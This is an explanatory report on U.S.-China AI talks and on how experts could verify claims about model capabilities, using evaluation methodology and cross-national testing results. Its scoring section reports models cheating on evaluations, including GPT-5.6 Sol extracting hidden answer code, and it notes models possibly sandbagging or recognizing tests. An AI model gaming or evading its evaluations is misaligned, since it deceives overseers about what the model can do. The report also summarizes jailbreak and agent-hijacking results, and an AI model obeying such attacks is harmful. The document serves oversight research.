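# Technical experts in U.S.-China talks on artificial intelligence: expert channels and the verification of AI capabilities

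## What an expert channel is and who would take part

An expert channel is a standing arrangement through which technical specialists from two countries exchange information, whether or not their governments run it. The United States and China have reason to want one for artificial intelligence because their diplomats have difficulty judging claims about particular systems. When one government says that its newest AI model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network without human guidance, the other has to decide whether to believe it. It cannot check the claim by satellite, as it could count missile silos. The speaker's manner reveals little, since the speaker is usually repeating what a company's engineers reported, and the engineers may be wrong.

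Such claims matter more now that AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps by itself, have broken into real systems. According to the American broadcaster VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent next broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would want to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an attack was not ordered.

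As of December 2026, the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of a serious AI incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). In November, the "real questions" were still what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the line, according to Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times.

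### Models, tests and claims

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training one produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's parameters or "weights". Whoever holds that file controls who can examine the model.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets outsiders send in questions and receive answers. The developer can monitor the questions, filter the answers or withdraw the service. An outside tester has only the developer's word that the version being tested is the one customers will use next month. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and cannot recall them. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and test the model without permission. They can also train it further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

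This puts the two countries in unequal positions. The best-known Chinese developers publish many of their strongest models, while the leading American ones mostly keep theirs closed. An American laboratory can download a Chinese model and test it on a practice network without telling anyone in China. A Chinese laboratory needs access from the company to test a closed American model the same way, and the U.S. government may forbid it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies on both sides, describes a 2026 order under U.S. export regulations to bar "foreign nationals" from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, for fear that foreign adversaries would get around its safeguards.

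The split does not strictly follow nationality, since American companies have published some open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. A downloaded model also provides no evidence about a stronger one that the same company has finished but not released.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. To evaluate a model's ability to attack networks, testers typically build a vulnerable practice network, give the model tools and a time limit, and record how far it gets. The result depends heavily on those conditions and on the testers' skill.

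Verification means checking another party's claim with evidence that does not depend on that party's word. A company may evaluate its model carefully and publish every figure, but a foreign government that has to take those figures on trust has not verified them. A promise the two presidents have already made has the same gap. Bessent says that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

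### The tracks

Diplomats sort international talks by who attends. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments and can commit them. Track 2 talks include only non-officials, such as scholars, retired generals and company researchers, who cannot commit their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials join non-officials but attend in a private capacity, so they can listen and try out ideas without those ideas becoming their government's position.

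The unofficial tracks are useful to governments partly because nobody has to take responsibility for the results. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, took part in several Track 2 discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that people there speak more candidly and feel no need to reach a public consensus. Ideas can also pass from one track to another. After China cut off military talks in 2022, the U.S. official Sarah Beran and her colleagues used Track 2 meetings to try out ideas about the level at which the talks might resume and the topics they might cover. They then took the results into formal negotiations, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to restart the military dialogue.

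These labels don't show whether anyone at a meeting has ever tested a model. A Track 1 meeting can consist entirely of generalists, and some of the best testers in both countries can attend a Track 2 meeting but have no power to act on what they learn. An expert channel could run on any of the tracks, and what it could achieve depends more on the work its members do there than on its track.

### Four jobs for experts

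A call to involve experts can mean at least four things: advising a delegation, exchanging methods, testing jointly and verifying a claim. These require different people and different degrees of access, and the listening government learns more from some than from others. For example, a delegation might hear the claim introduced earlier, "Our model cannot carry out a network attack alone."

**Advising a delegation.** An adviser works for one side and helps its negotiators understand what they hear. If the other side said that its model cannot attack a network alone, she would point out that "alone" might mean without a person typing commands or without a person choosing the target. "Cannot" might mean that the model failed in ten attempts or in ten thousand. She would also ask whether the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a network may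 still be able to. The delegation can use these questions to press for a more exact statement. But the adviser has not seen the model, and a speaker who is willing to lie can answer all her questions falsely.

Diplomats and White House staff ran the first government talks on AI between the two countries, in Geneva in May 2024, and Asia Society believes the talks sorely lacked technical expertise. It also considers this the main reason the Geneva channel did not outlast the change of U.S. administration. That seems to overstate the importance of staffing, since a new president can drop a well-staffed channel too. It is easier to accept that a delegation without technical experts has no good way to tell a precise claim from a vague one.

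In an **exchange of methods**, specialists from both sides explain to each other how they test models. If American testers credited a model with an attack only when it completed every step, from first entry to the theft of a file, while Chinese testers scored each stage separately, "our model cannot do this" would mean different things to the two delegations, and neither would notice. Explaining the methods removes that confusion without either side handing over a model. According to The Straits Times, Bessent described something similar before the November summit, saying he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

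A detailed account of a test for attack skills reveals which attacks the testers worry about and how much skill they consider alarming. A U.S. executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. According to Asia Society, the benchmark is classified because published thresholds could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive operations. Specialists may therefore be able to discuss how to design a fair test in general, but not the test their own government relies on.

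In **joint testing**, two teams run the same test on the same model and examine the same record of what happened. For the network claim, they would agree on a practice network, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and what counts as success. Either side can download an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model has to give the foreign team access or at least let it watch the test.

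American and British government testers worked together in this way in late 2024 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but their countries are close allies and the companies consented. If a model breaks into the practice network without help, both sides have seen that the claim is false. If it does not, they know only that this version did not break in under these conditions with these testers, which is useful but falls far short of showing that the model cannot do it.

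To verify a claim about what an AI model can do, the other side needs evidence beyond the claimant's word that the model being tested is the one the claim describes and that nobody weakened it for the test. It also needs to be confident that the testers drew out the best the model could do. If the claim covers everything a country has built, the other side also needs some assurance that no stronger model is running elsewhere. A joint test can help at most with drawing out the model's best performance, because the side making the claim also supplies the model.

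A single successful attack refutes the claim, but failed attacks can't fully prove it, however many there are. A verifier can therefore give a government only a degree of confidence, with reasons, and the government has to decide whether that is enough for its purpose. Low confidence may be enough for a joint press statement, but a promise to hold back a military system would require much more.

The jobs also suit different diplomatic tracks. Only governments need advisers for their delegations. University researchers can exchange methods and test open-weight models together without seeking government approval, provided that their laws and employers allow it. But verifying a government's claims about its closed or secret systems requires that government to grant access, or at least not prevent it.

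The incident channel would need experts who can do the adviser's work quickly. If Beijing reports a runaway AI agent, someone in Washington has to judge within hours whether the report matches American network logs. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that the channel would likely need some dedicated technical staff, who he suggested could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

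### The bodies that could supply the experts

The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main civilian tester of frontier models. CAISI, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. Asia Society believes it has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other U.S. government body. CAISI can make recommendations, but it does not decide whether a company may release a model.

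A second group of experts specializes in nuclear matters. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with the national laboratories to assess, in a Top Secret setting, whether Anthropic's models could help someone build nuclear or radiological weapons. These specialists could advise a U.S. delegation immediately, but they may not be able to tell their Chinese counterparts much.

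Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before their release. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It matters to a U.S.-China channel because it is a third party with long experience testing American models, although Beijing might reasonably question the neutrality of such a close American ally.

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country abroad on AI safety. Asia Society counts it among China's "emerging technical networks" and judges that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks. The institutions themselves do much of the hands-on work. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, builds large models and publishes evaluations of their risks. Concordia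 AI, a Beijing-based organization outside government, studies AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign specialists together, so it would fit more naturally in Track 2 than in a government delegation.

The leading American AI companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All of these except Meta, along with Microsoft, are on Asia Society's list of companies that voluntarily allow CAISI to evaluate their advanced models. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Private firms built most of the systems that the two governments want to discuss, and they hold the closed weights and the detailed records of tests and accidents, so a government that wants to make a credible statement about one of these models must first ask the company.

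## Why a capability claim cannot be judged without testing expertise

A company that has to tell a government what its model can do usually gives a test result. That result depends on a series of decisions by the testers, most of which had more than one sensible answer, even though it looks like a property of the model, much as range is a property of a missile. Someone who has never run such a test has little chance of spotting which decision mattered.

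Controlled tests are good evidence of how much a score depends on the test conditions, because testers can change one condition while keeping the model the same. They are weaker evidence of how a model would perform outside the laboratory. For example, a model's score on a practice network is not enough to predict how it would do against a bank whose security staff are watching.

### Choosing the tasks

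Testers rarely measure the capability a government fears, because that would be slow, expensive or dangerous, so they choose tasks to stand in for it. For biological weapons, they usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring method. The questions are written ones about biology and laboratory work. The best models outscore human experts on some of these benchmarks, but the scores alone don't show that a model could enable an amateur to do a virologist's work.

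*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 volunteers with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

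Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' strong benchmark scores did not carry over to the volunteers' work. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The volunteers may also have lacked the skill to use the models effectively, although those who used them more did no better at growing cells. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

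A delegate would be just as wrong to read "no significant difference" as "AI is no help". So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (well over a doubling). The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst case.

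A task can also be a poor choice because models may have already seen it in training. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, was for a time the standard test of coding ability. OpenAI, which had helped to create it, stopped using it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the problems come from public code that many developers train their models on. Every frontier model that the company checked could reproduce details of some problems, or their original solutions, from memory. A rising score might therefore reflect better programming or more exposure to the answers.

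### Elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training and computing time. Computing time is the easiest of these to vary. Testers limit it by capping the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. They do this partly because long runs cost money and partly because an equal limit makes models easier to compare.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking tasks under several limits on the number of tokens they could use per task. It expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models have a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The past year's progress also looks about 60% steeper at the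 higher limit. Two governments that tested the same models under different limits could therefore disagree about how capable the models are and how long there is to prepare.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it keeps to a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The low limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but a government that wants to know the worst a model could do to its power grid needs a test with a much higher one.

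Attackers could afford the higher limit too. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of around $10 for a 50-million-token run and a maximum of under $60. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper on AISI's larger simulated attacks, reports the same pattern across seven models, with no plateau. On a benchmark of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget, so an adviser has to know the field being tested as well as how to calculate the effect of a larger budget.

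A developer might base the claim "Our model cannot carry out a network attack alone" on tests that it stopped too early. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps, and AISI found that no model could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped every run at 10 million tokens could truthfully report that its model had failed every time.

### The harness

The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. Its effect on test results can be larger than the difference between two generations of models.

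ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, on the same day.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains almost none of the gap. The Provider Adapter score is 98.6% at the highest level and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", which is still far above the best Standard result. In these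 games, better memory improved Astra's score more than additional reasoning did.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and later also dropped its oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

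OpenAI, which benefits from the higher numbers, argues that testers should run a model the way its customers do. ARC Prize wants one minimal setup for every company's model, so that special features don't distort the comparison. ARC Prize's approach seems better for ranking models, but OpenAI's seems better for judging danger, because an attacker would use the best setup available.

### The number of runs

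A model may succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study of AI attacks on realistic practice networks, lists high variation between runs among the weaknesses of current systems. Testers therefore repeat each task, but long simulated attacks take time and money, so they often stop after ten runs or fewer.

AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from the first look around its network to full control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI says a newer version of the same model, which it received later, finished in 6 of 10.

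The rise from 30% to 60% in these runs does not show that the model became twice as good at attacking networks between versions. A negotiator who sees the two figures will probably conclude that it did, and she might then demand monthly retesting or accuse the other side of hiding a breakthrough.

Each run is like the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, so three successes in ten runs could come from many different true success rates. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of plausible rates. Its lower end is the rate at which a model would succeed in three or more of ten runs only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would succeed in three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The exact interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 of 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 of 10, so any true rate between 26% and 65% fits both results.

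Two versions can have different success rates even if their intervals overlap, but chance alone could also produce a gap this large. If both versions really finished 45% of their runs, two sets of ten would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

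The same numbers would be equally weak evidence of a decrease. If a government announced that its engineers had halved a model's ability to attack networks, and offered a drop from 6 of 10 to 3 of 10 as proof, the other side would have no good reason to be convinced.

A score of zero is easy to misread, because a model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%, by the same method. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which targets an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness against industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. A delegation told only that the earlier version "could not complete the industrial attack" would probably have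 drawn a false conclusion, even though the statement was true.

The negotiator was probably right that the newer version was stronger, but these 20 runs gave her only weak evidence for that and no useful evidence for "twice". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which the newer version scores much higher than the earlier one. It puts the newer version about seven months ahead of the trend in models' scores since early 2025 (3 to 13 months at 90% confidence). The earlier version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains the public argument about whether Mythos was overhyped, since some sceptics were citing the earlier version's scores. The index includes AISI's simulated attacks, so it is not a fully independent check, but most of its data come from elsewhere.

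Testing on too few tasks makes an estimate uncertain, just as too few runs do. AISI's estimates for long hacking tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more. METR, a non-profit that tests how well models work by themselves, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A press release would probably give the 162 minutes and leave out the range.

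### Scoring

After the runs, someone has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026) ran into this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR's horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, a lower bar than AISI's 80%. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

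| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting such an attempt as a failure is reasonable, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. There is also a case for counting it as a success, because finding the hidden answer takes skill, and someone who wants a model to break into a computer does not care whether it follows the rules. Leaving the attempts out, which looks neutral, gave METR no data on several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

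The choice affects which model appears to be ahead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

Evaluators can't rely on a model to report its own cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat some of the time, and that the models described this as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. AISI staff therefore read the transcripts by hand before publishing a score. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results, but it warns that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

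Scoring errors can also make a model look worse than it is. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it found that many automatic checks marked correct programs as wrong. One check looked for a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Those flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, so the 59.4% figure is easy to misquote as the rate for the whole benchmark.

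A low score may also mean that the model recognized the test and behaved differently, or that the developer or the model itself deliberately held back. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Even a test conducted honestly does not establish whether the tested model is the one in use.

### Comparing the result with a threshold

Governments and companies mostly care about thresholds, the levels of ability at which someone has promised to act. Every earlier choice in testing affects whether a model is judged to have reached one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. If the developer sets the token limit, it has considerable control over whether its own promise applies.

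The threshold also has to describe what the test measures. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but was not sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. If the threshold were "can take over a defended network", completing the test in ten out of ten attempts would be little evidence that a model had reached it.

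If a threshold concerns attacks on small, neglected networks, a success rate of three in ten may already be too high. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt who tries five times has an 83% chance of getting through at least once, provided failed attempts go unnoticed. A negotiator might be wrongly reassured to hear that the system fails most of the time.

Sometimes experts have no usable score and must still judge whether a model has reached a threshold. METR rejected all three of its horizons for Sol but still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. That judgment may well be correct, but it is an expert opinion based partly on the developer's data. METR was also working under a non-disclosure agreement. It says that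 OpenAI's review of its report changed no conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on secret information. "An independent tester found the model below the threshold" would be a fair one-line summary, but a foreign government would want to know much more before relying on it.

### Would a good summary be enough?

Most diplomats who negotiated nuclear treaties were not physicists. They read briefings, asked scientists when they were stuck, and still reached agreements. AI negotiators may likewise need only a careful summary from someone who understands the tests.

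People without testing expertise can understand some caveats about capability claims. In its short account of Sol, METR gives all three horizons and says that none of them is robust. A diplomat could read it in a few minutes and understand the warning. Nobody needs to know how to build a harness to understand that Astra got different scores with two different harnesses.

But METR had no stake in making Sol look strong or weak, and it chose to show the alternatives. In a negotiation, the summary often comes from the side making the claim. Even in good faith, people tend to leave out the test conditions when they repeat a score. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as the most that the benchmark can measure. News outlets then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol was tested with the Standard harness and Astra with the Provider Adapter.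 The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made the same comparison.

On the Standard harness, the comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement, so readers who saw the wrong numbers got roughly the right idea. A diplomat can't count on errors being that harmless. In the Sol case, a summary that gave only one of METR's horizons would have changed the ranking of the two leading American companies' models, and its reader would have had no way of noticing. To ask what happened to the cheating attempts, the reader would have to know that models cheat on tests and that testers must decide how to handle it.

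A written briefing also cannot cover questions that nobody anticipated. If the other side offers a new figure during the talks, someone on the delegation has to recognize what is missing from it before the delegation replies. That person doesn't have to lead the talks or hold high rank, but does need to have run evaluations recently, because the tests go out of date. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An adviser relying only on the first announcement would have been recommending a faulty test.

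Experts in the same episode gave different answers. OpenAI's automated review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, while the engineers OpenAI hired counted 249. ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about what a fair harness is, and METR would not choose among its own three figures. A delegation that brings a tester should not expect her to produce the one correct number, and the two sides may well argue for longer if both bring testers.

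Their arguments would at least be about things negotiators can write down, such as the token limit, the harness, the number of runs and the treatment of cheating. If the two sides cannot agree on one set of conditions, they can still agree to test under both sets. ARC Prize now plans to do this on its own leaderboard, publishing Standard and Provider Adapter scores together with the conditions labelled.

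## What American and Chinese testers have found in each other's models

Testers in the United States and Britain already examine Chinese models, Chinese testers examine American ones, and both publish the results. They do this without any channel between Washington and Beijing, so the other side has not agreed to the tasks, limits or scoring beforehand.

### Early American tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

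In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost every benchmark, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

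The gap in safeguards was much larger. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around a model's rules, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to be "hijacked", which means following malicious instructions that an attacker has planted in something they are reading, such as an email.

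The hijacking result matters to any company that lets such an agent handle its mail. The jailbreak result is less important than it seems, because anyone can train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests.

CAISI next evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, both Chinese models scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, however, Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5, 93.1% to 91.8%. Later Chinese models are also close to the American ones on exam-style questions and well behind on long tasks that require tools.

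### The gap in months

That profile makes it hard to say how far behind a Chinese model is. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's own runs, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of five exam-style tests in science and mathematics. But it scored 32% to Opus's 46% on hacking exercises, and 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

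CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so no developer can have trained on the answers. But this also means DeepSeek can't rerun the test to check the result. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public benchmark, which makes it unlikely that CAISI set the model up badly.

To turn scores into months, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit all the results and puts them on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. It then looks up when American models reached the same level.

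V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of 28. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The method gives each model a single score for ability, although V4 Pro is much better at mathematics than at hacking. CAISI weights its five fields equally, and a government that cared only about hacking would get a different gap from the same data.

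Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it gave 70 short tasks to V4 Pro and to GLM-5.2, which comes from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The models had five attempts at each task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institute also ran both models ten times on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company, with up to 100 million tokens per run. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

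| Chinese model | Tester | Test | Closest American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 32-step attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields combined | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
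| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's main finding is that both models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This understates V4 Pro's lag, because V4 Pro did worse on the 32-step attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not itself at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

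A gap of four months doesn't mean that an open-weight model will match today's best model four months from now. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

Price may matter as much as the capability gap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus.

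### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most detailed Chinese tests of American models. It uses a risk-management framework that it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework's "red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release, and in the red zone it should suspend development or deployment.

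Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this scheme to 18 models, including five closed American models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the lab could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

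A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Its hacking test has 32 practice environments, ranging from one faulty server to chains of machines and sites behind a firewall. A model passes if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335 out of 1, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-max, scored 0.190, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (0.161) and Grok 4 (0.012). A state-backed Chinese laboratory ranked two American models above every Chinese model it tested, which is consistent with what CAISI found using different tasks.

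The paper is inconsistent about whether any model got past any of the three firewalls. According to the text, none did, but the results table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1 getting past one each, and the total scores include those successes. Without them, Claude would drop to about 0.269 and GPT-5.2 to about 0.213, and both would still lead. The discrepancy still matters because a government might use an AI model's ability to get through a commercial firewall by itself as a threshold. If American and Chinese testers were in regular contact, they could probably resolve it with one email.

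Liu and colleagues also concluded that no model could complete a multi-stage attack. They tested models available by the end of January 2026, and their finding was out of date within months, when Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack.

It is unclear how much weight Shanghai's results carry in Beijing. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the Western institutes, the laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry, and safety is not its stated focus. But *AI Safety in China #26* reports that its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety group of TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards. Such tests also come from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the institute's frontier-risk benchmark.

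### Did the two sides find the same thing?

Some American advocates of talks cite Shanghai's results as a sign that the two countries now see the same dangers. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace writes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's own.

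Clark (2025) put it more loosely in issue 422 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, writing that the Shanghai findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". He was comparing them with findings from Western laboratories in general, and was writing about the July 2025 report, not the later one.

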